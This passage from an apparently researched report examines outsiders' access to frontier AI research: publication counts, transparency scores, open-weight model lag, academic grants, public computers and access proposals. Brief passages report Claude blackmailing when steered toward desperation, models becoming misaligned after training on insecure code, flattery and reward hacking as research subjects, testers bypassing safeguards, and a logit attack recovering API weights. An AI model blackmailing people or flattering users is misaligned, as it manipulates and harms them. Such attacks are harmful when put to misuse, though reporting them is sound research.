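Current and former staff told Nolan that DeepMind had also shifted its focus to improving and selling Gemini, at the expense of long-term science. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and were suddenly asked to build products. In the year to July 2026, DeepMind reassigned most of the people who wrote the AlphaFold2 paper, some of them to Gemini projects. The lab was under growing pressure by then, and Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines in recent months.

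A lab that moves scientists from research to products will publish less even if it approves every paper they submit, so a drop in its paper count doesn't show how much the lab is withholding.

### Counting papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted the papers on generative AI that five big companies published from January 2020 to March 2025. Their study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, came from the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit. They divided the credit for each paper by authorship, so a company with two of the four authors got half a paper and half its citations.

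| Company | Papers | Citations per paper | Share of the five companies' citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 | 15% |
| Meta | 64 | 196 | 11% |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 | 7% |
| Google DeepMind, with the rest of Google | 969 | 72 | 58% |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 | 10% |

The citation shares are not very reliable. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked about 13,000 citations to an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Adding them would raise OpenAI's share to 23 per cent. Citations also build up over years, so a company can keep a large share long after it stops publishing its best methods. OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in 2020, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the same kind of information.

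Strauss and colleagues also found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest the lab may have been holding papers back from competitors, but they also mention its move from pure research to building Gemini.

A count also depends on where the researchers look. Anthropic puts much of its interpretability research on its own website. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, the large public database they used for the other companies, so they had to collect Anthropic's work from its site. A count of formal publications can therefore miss the research that Douglas praised for its openness.

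Leaving out web pages also changes the mix of subjects. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's documents, found the word "ethics" or a variant of it in 17.2 per cent of papers by OpenAI staff or their co-authors (31 of 180) and in 3.8 per cent of the company's web articles.

Paper counts also leave out code, data and weights, which outsiders often need more than the papers. The Berkeley students who trained a model to play Countdown needed Alibaba's weights far more than an article about them. But weights aren't always enough. The group in Singapore could correct DeepSeek's training rule only because DeepSeek had published it.

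### Which safety subjects the companies cover

Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability within their larger collection, using a language model to help sort them. The papers came from the five companies in the table and six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington.

Safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations in the area than any of the six universities. The companies' best-known work was on alignment and on testing models before release. Academics focused much more on ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats people differently by race or income.

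Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative-AI papers for words about risks in everyday use. The last column shows the number of academic papers per company paper.

| Subject | Academic papers | Company papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
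| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Auditing and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

Companies published relatively few papers on misinformation, medicine and finance, and relatively many on errors, which paying customers notice quickly. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots, although families had already sued Character.ai over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Only four papers in the database covered moderating and filtering model output, a large part of how companies keep a product safe.

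The universities did little better, with about 6 per cent of their papers on these subjects, compared with 4 per cent of the companies'. The study is good evidence that both groups neglected the subjects, but weaker evidence that the companies were unusually bad. Searching abstracts for particular words also misses papers that use other words. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, some of which discuss persuasion.

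Academics have an excuse that companies lack, because the companies hold the records of real conversations that a researcher needs to find out whether an assistant flatters its users or gives bad medical advice over months of use. Interpretability research on a downloaded model doesn't need such records. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give vetted academics limited samples with personal details protected, and let accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements. They also propose protecting companies and researchers from some lawsuits, since the records might otherwise be used against the companies that shared them.

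### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures whether companies have disclosed particular facts, which counting papers can't show. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored 13 companies on 100 questions, giving one point for each satisfactory disclosure. Thirty-four questions concern what went into the company's main model, including 20 on data, 9 on computing and 3 on training methods. Another 30 concern the model and its tests, and 36 concern its use after release.

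The questions include how much computation the final training run took, how much the company used in total including experiments, and whether it describes its data in enough detail for others to recreate it. Companies can submit a report on themselves and contest their scores. The researchers assembled the information for six companies that did not submit a report.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
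|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall from 58 to 41 partly reflects changes in the questions and in which companies were scored. Wan and colleagues rewrote the questions for 2025 and made several of them harder. They also added four companies that scored badly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for nearly half of the fall.

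The method also explains part of the rise in 2024. That year the researchers began asking companies for reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. In 2025 the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that its model took 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, but gave no figure in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost 6 or fewer. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. Meta had described the training of Llama 3 at length. It did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the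 Decline* (2025).

The companies disclosed least about training data, computing, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and design. Most companies published test results, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much a model has memorised, which was the problem with SWE-bench Verified.

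IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition. Writer and AI21 Labs came next, and none of these three companies makes a frontier model. The five large American companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored in the middle.

The five companies with open-weight models scored higher on average than the eight without, but mostly because of IBM and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the bottom half. DeepSeek scored low even though its reports explain its training rule, its sparse attention and its agent tasks. Only three of the index's questions concern methods, so a company can publish a new training method in full and barely raise its score. The index is more useful to a regulator, or to a customer worried about copyright, than to an academic looking for a method that works at scale.

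### Why companies publish some subjects and not others

Companies are evidently still publishing. Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools for free in May 2025, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 that December, eight months after news of its publication embargo. Neither has explained how it trains its best models. People usually explain the difference by the commercial value of what the companies withhold, or by the benefit of publishing the rest to safety, recruitment or reputation.

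Commercial value is the best-supported explanation for what companies withhold. OpenAI named competition as a reason for withholding GPT-4's details, Hassabis said the same of Google, and the DeepMind scientists described rules aimed at strategic papers. The explanation also fits what companies do publish fairly well. A rival could use a recipe for long context in its next model, but would gain little from learning which feature in Claude responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which published the most about training large models, were trying to catch up and had less of a lead to lose, though they kept their data private.

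Openness can also be good for business. According to Stanford CRFM, the four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses scored around five times as many points on data, computing and methods as the rest. Most people who chat with a model never ask where its training data came from, but a bank that builds on one has reasons to.

The safety argument for sharing interpretability tools, even with competitors, is that a method for finding dangerous behaviour protects more people if every developer can use it. It's hard to confirm that this is why companies publish, because the same releases also win goodwill and attract recruits. Unflattering results are a better test, since a company that cared only about its image would suppress them. Anthropic published its finding that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it more likely to blackmail someone. According to its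 scientists, DeepMind held back papers on Gemini's weaknesses. It did publish its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, but those reflected badly on a research method rather than a product.

Companies rarely publish their frontier models' results on standard tests of fairness, privacy and similar aspects of safety, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Such results would let customers compare models from different companies.

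For about a decade, big technology companies recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. After ChatGPT, the leading companies began asking staff to keep their results secret. If researchers cared a great deal about publishing, the more secretive labs should now have trouble hiring.

DeepMind's share of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki Data tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about 12 people worldwide for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Tom Hurd, who founded Zeki Data, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules.

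A ban on publishing may have pushed some people out of DeepMind, but its staff mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and the prospect of owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Neither of those companies publishes how it trains its best models, and both have still grown quickly. In 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one it lost, and Anthropic hired 22. Anthropic may be getting some of the benefit of openness from its interpretability papers.

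Wan and colleagues suggest that the five large American companies publish enough to score in the middle of the index because they want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain nothing from a very high one. Strauss and colleagues give fear of lawsuits as another reason to limit what they publish. AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits by early 2025, and a careful internal study of copied text or harm to users could help the people suing. This would explain why companies write so little about copyright, but the universities wrote only three papers on it even though nobody was suing them.

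## Who can use the strongest models and computers by late 2026

Companies that disclose little about how they make their best models still let outsiders use them, and some now give academics free accounts. However, these companies keep some of their strongest systems for their own staff. Other developers, most of them Chinese, release the weights of somewhat less capable models. Researchers have to use one of these open models if they want to study a model's internals, but will usually prefer a closed model if they just want the best research assistant.

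### How far behind are open-weight models?

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones is to find out how long ago a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026, it reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6, scored 158.2.

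Other measurements give longer lags. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The US government has a stake in that comparison, but the forum post *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, found a similar lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. On public tests, it found a lag of only 4 to 6 months. The private tests are probably the better guide, because public questions can leak into training data and developers can tune their models to widely reported tests.

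The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for hacking and about 7 months for judging photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and an improved version, K3.1 Pro, in October. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro ranked fourth among all models on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 55 points, 11 more than K3. The scores below are from a later version of that index, published in Artificial Analysis' November comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*. K3.1 Pro scores 46 on this version. The last column assumes 2 bytes per weight.

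| Model | Developer | Score | Weights | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 46 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 terabytes |
| Hy4 | Tencent, China | 35 | 774 billion | 1.5 terabytes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 33 | 552 billion | 1.1 terabytes |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 32 | 753 billion | 1.5 terabytes |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 26 | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 terabytes |
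| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 20 | 27 billion | 54 gigabytes |
| K2-Horizon | MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | 18 | 375 billion | 750 gigabytes |

A group with a single 80-gigabyte chip can run only one of these models, Qwen3.8, whose score is less than half of K3.1 Pro's. Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the memory needed, but even at half a byte per weight, K3.1 Pro would fill more than a dozen of these chips. K2-Horizon, the only fully open model in the table, has the lowest score.

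Groups without enough chips can rent a large model. By 27 July, seven companies were offering K3 through the service OpenRouter, most at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Willison (2026). An ordinary rented model gives no more access to activations than a closed one. But anyone can keep a copy of the weights, so an experiment can continue elsewhere if a provider drops the model.

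Open-weight developers have also begun to withhold some abilities. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from parts of K3.1 Pro's training, saying it did not want to release weights that would advance the most dangerous hacking skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81 per cent, while a similar version without this restriction scored 90.5 per cent. Moonshot has reason to be concerned, since Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack. If other developers follow Moonshot, academics who study computer security may have to rely more on closed models.

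### Which models scientists choose

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the text of 21 million articles and identified 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models in their research. About 40 per cent of these used only one family of models. They are the most informative about which models scientists prefer, because a study that compares many models doesn't show which one its authors would choose.

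In the first half of 2026, 44 per cent of the papers that used only one model family used an open-weight one. The share using OpenAI's GPT models had fallen from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 22 per cent, while Meta's Llama had dropped from 12 per cent in 2025 to 8.6 per cent. About 60 per cent of the papers using open-weight models used Chinese ones, or roughly a quarter of all single-family papers.

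Much of this growth came from China. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimated that a paper with a first or last author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1 per cent chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2 per cent for papers with no visible link to China. Authors at Chinese institutions were slightly less likely than others to use open-weight models from elsewhere, which suggests that openness itself did not attract them. Price, language and availability are more likely reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, don't offer their models in mainland China.

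The estimates for China are less certain than the overall trend. Dunivin could identify the first or last author's country for just 39.5 per cent of the 2026 papers that used only Qwen. The study also classifies whole model families as open or closed, though Alibaba sells some Qwen models only through an API. A researcher who used an open-weight model may also have rented access to it without handling the weights.

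Trišović and colleagues studied scientists' use of pretrained models of every kind, with data up to 2024. Scientists typically used models that were three to six years old by the time they published their papers, with an average age of 3.3 years in linguistics and 6 in physics. In 2015, the average model scientists used was 5.4 times as large as the average new model, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model scientists used.

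These figures don't show that the delay is harming science, since an old image classifier may be all a biologist needs. Papers that used a model ten times as large got about 1.2 times as many citations, but well-funded groups can afford large models and tend to get more citations anyway. The delay matters more to people who study AI itself, because a behaviour found in a five-year-old model may no longer occur in new ones.

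### OpenAI's free accounts

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers on 29 July 2026, with free accounts for 100,000 researchers through 2027. The program started with 10,000 places, but more than 13,000 people applied in the first wave. Each could bring up to four colleagues, so they were asking for as many as 65,000 places. On 10 August, OpenAI said in an update to *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that it would choose among eligible applicants by lottery.

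In November, OpenAI raised the target to 200,000 researchers. *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offers 50,000 new first-come, first-served grants, each covering the applicant and up to two collaborators. The new accounts appear less generous than the earlier ones. In July, OpenAI promised access to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, then among its strongest models. The November grants provide up to 12 months of ChatGPT Plus, one of its ordinary paid plans.

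Applicants to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years, so a doctoral student can't apply alone. The eligible fields are the natural sciences, engineering, mathematics and computer science. The list omits linguistics, economics and psychology, the fields that Trišović and colleagues found had moved to larger models fastest.

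The programme is part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research through 2027. OpenAI gains users and may study how they work with ChatGPT, but by default it doesn't train models on their data.

### What an account leaves out

A ChatGPT account can help with a great deal of research, but it isn't much use for studying the model itself. The user sees a product that combines the model with hidden instructions, filters and tools, and OpenAI can change any of these. Suppose a psychologist finds that ChatGPT flatters people less often in December than it did in September. OpenAI may have retrained the model, replaced it or added a sentence to its instructions, and the psychologist can't test these changes separately to find out which one mattered. Account holders also can't read the model's activations or suppress its internal features.

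An API is better for experiments because companies usually offer dated model versions that stay the same until they are retired. OpenAI has a separate Researcher Access Program that gives API credits to qualifying projects, according to R&D World.

But companies eventually withdraw even dated versions of their models. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was withdrawing its Codex programming model, although about a hundred papers had relied on it. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept it available to them through the access programme. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, so outsiders can no longer query the model in which it found the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Anthropic has since promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which would make future access possible but doesn't guarantee it.

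Contracts also restrict research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. They want to stop rivals from copying abilities by distillation, and the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic. But the rule also creates uncertainty for academics. LLaVA and SWE-smith trained open models on answers from closed ones, and a university lawyer might reasonably ask whether such a model competes with the company's. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation.

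Safety testers are often trying to get round a model's safeguards, but companies' terms usually forbid this. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test in good faith and disclose problems responsibly, or close their accounts. More than 350 people signed a letter supporting the proposal. The promise not to close accounts may matter more in practice, since a company can close an account in minutes without going to court. To prevent abuse, Longpre and colleagues suggested having universities or other independent bodies vet the testers.

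Supporters also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks. The office refused in October 2024, concluding that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own services. An exemption would therefore have done little about closed accounts.

### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic gives free API credits to outside researchers who work on AI safety and alignment. Researchers can use the credits to run experiments on Claude's behaviour, but the credits do not include access to its weights.

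The Anthropic Fellows programme, which produced the public circuit-tracing library, provides much more support. A fellowship lasts about four months, and one 2026 round offered $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. At $2 per GPU-hour, the computing budget would pay for ten GPUs running all month, while the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use four for a few days.

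However, fellows mostly use open models and public APIs, and don't normally get Claude's weights. They get money, as well as advice from mentors at Anthropic who know what happens in larger models and can tell them which ideas are worth trying. Douglas thought academics had lost this kind of help, but only a small number of people can get it as fellows.

### Unreleased models as researchers

Companies have always tested models before releasing them, but they now also use unreleased systems to do research. Epoch AI's data from May 2026, for example, list Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" as unreleased. Outsiders see only the results the companies choose to publish.

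One example of what this means for outsiders is a formula about gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, which physicists from several universities and OpenAI published in February 2026. Physicists use a quantity called an amplitude to calculate the probability that particles will interact in a certain way. According to the textbook argument, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation when one gluon has negative helicity (a measure of how its spin lines up with its motion) and all the others have positive helicity. The physicists found that this argument fails when the particles' momenta satisfy a special condition.

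Theorists worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand and got very complicated expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro, which anybody could pay to use, simplified these and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI system based on GPT-5.2 then worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026) lists the formula among early results from AI working closely with theorists.

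Outsiders can check this result thoroughly. They can evaluate the formula for small numbers of gluons and compare the answers with the hand calculations. They can also test the formula against a known rule that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones, or follow the proof, whose validity doesn't depend on who or what found it.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the 12-hour run without access to the internal system. Outside researchers therefore can't find out how often the system would fail on the same problem, whether it could solve a slightly different one, or how much the result depended on its instructions. One published success is weak evidence of reliability, because a company has no obligation to publish its failures.

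Work with released models is easier to examine. OpenAI reports that three computer scientists, Saha, Xu and Ye, used GPT-5.5 Pro to help work out a proof about the limits of algorithms for high-dimensional geometry, then checked and refined the proof themselves. Until OpenAI retires the model, another group could give it the same problem a hundred times and count the successes.

The difference matters most for research on AI itself. If an internal system can suggest better training methods, the company can use them in its next model months before outsiders have a comparable assistant. A four-month lag between released models would then understate the difference between what company researchers and academics can do.

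### Public computers

Governments have tried to help by buying computers for academics to share. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, which can supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year.

Using all its chips, Isambard-AI could train DeepSeek-V3 in about three weeks, assuming those chips are about as fast as DeepSeek's. At the speed assumed earlier, a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take it more than seven years.

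How the operators divide computing time matters as much as the total. If 1,000 research groups shared Isambard-AI equally, each would get about five chips, which is close to what a typical academic paper on large models already reports. Small shares help groups that have nothing, but they don't produce evidence from large-scale experiments. To support those experiments, the operators would have to give one project thousands of chips for weeks and turn many others away. Switzerland did something like this for Apertus.

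The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on government computers and access to equipment and cloud services donated by companies, including $30 million worth from Nvidia and $20 million in credits from Microsoft. The pilot has supported hundreds of projects. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, but in 2025 the National Science Foundation offered up to $35 million over five years for an organisation to run a permanent version. That pays for coordination rather than a large new computer, so the programme still depends on contributions from agencies and companies.

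By October 2025, the European Union had selected 19 "AI factories", centres that combine public supercomputers with technical help for start-ups, small businesses and scientists. The largest machine in the network, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips. It would need around 20 months for the same frontier run, if nobody else used it. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and wants to raise €20 billion to help build them. Private investors are to provide much of the money, so academics can't assume they will get a large share of the computing time.

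### Academics who leave for companies

Academic research depends on keeping skilled researchers as well as on having computers. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues, traced researchers' careers through their publications and found a growing net flow from universities to industry, especially from elite universities to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Researchers who worked on deep learning or whose papers had more impact were more likely to move. Their citations rose after they moved, but the advantage faded over time.

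Success on a small budget can lead to a job at a company. Keller Jordan joined OpenAI after developing the Muon optimiser in public. Shunyu Yao, who helped create SWE-bench and SWE-agent at Princeton, also went to OpenAI. Universities still have the researchers' published work, but they lose the people best placed to continue it and teach students. Better access to computers might persuade some to stay, though it would not change the difference in pay.

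### Proposals to widen access

One proposal is for companies to release small "analog" models, trained on the same kinds of data and with the same methods as their frontier models. Training a model with 10 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost around $830,000 at the prices used earlier, roughly 0.1 per cent of the cost of the $700 million frontier run. Companies already train small models to predict how large ones will turn out, so some suitable models may exist.

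An analog of Claude would let outside researchers test Anthropic's findings on a model closer to Claude than Qwen or Llama are. If a behavior appeared in the analog but not in other small models, researchers would have reason to suspect that Anthropic's data or training methods caused it. Google's Gemma models partly serve this purpose for Gemini. Google says it builds them from the same research and technology as Gemini, but it doesn't release their training data.

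Results from small models can be misleading, however. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests with insecure code, only two very large open models became misaligned every time, so a small analog might have shown no misalignment. The company could reduce this problem by running some of the outsiders' experiments on both models and publishing how often the results agree. The harder objection is that rivals could also study the analog for clues about the company's data and methods.

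Another option is to let researchers run experiments inside a closed model on the company's own computers, as the National Deep Inference Fabric does with open models. Bucknall and Trager suggested a special research API of this kind in 2023. It would answer the scientific question directly, since the researcher would be studying the frontier model itself. But even modest access to a model's numbers can reveal how the company built it. In the last step, a language model computes its logits as

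z = Wh

where h is a list of d activations and W is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each output z may contain 50,000 numbers or more, but all the outputs are mixtures of the same d columns of W. An outsider who collects more than d outputs and counts how many are independent therefore learns d, the model's width. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this fact to recover W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates, for two small OpenAI models at a cost of less than $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted their APIs.

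That attack revealed only one layer, but companies have good reason to think that an API for activations would reveal more. They could limit access to vetted researchers, cap the amount of data that leaves the system, or return only the result of an experiment. Each limit makes access safer for the company but less useful for exploration. A company that approves every experiment could also refuse those that might embarrass it, so an independent body would have to choose the researchers.

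Releasing the weights of retired models, as xAI did with Grok 2.5 in August 2025, would avoid many of these problems. If open-weight models are four to ten months behind, a two-year-old closed model is probably weaker than models anyone can already download, and releasing it would add little to what criminals can do. If Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet, outsiders could look for the features the company reported finding in it. Anthropic might still worry about revealing parts of the design that it continues to use, or private text that the model has memorised.

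Particle theorists usually work in small groups, and few can pay for frontier models or large computers. Fleming and colleagues want them to bargain as a group and build shared resources. They propose pooling access to models and computers, tests of which models can be trusted for which calculations, and records of how AI agents approach physics problems, including the failures. They point to USQCD, an organisation through which American specialists in one branch of particle theory have shared computers and software for more than two decades. A shared record of failures would be especially useful where companies publish only successes, but it would cover only the models that the physicists could use.

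Governments can also fund fully open models. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to an Ai2-led project to build open models for science. That is much less than the estimated cost of one frontier training run, so the models will probably remain behind the best closed ones. But outsiders should be able to inspect their data and repeat experiments on them years later, which they can't do with any of the free accounts.
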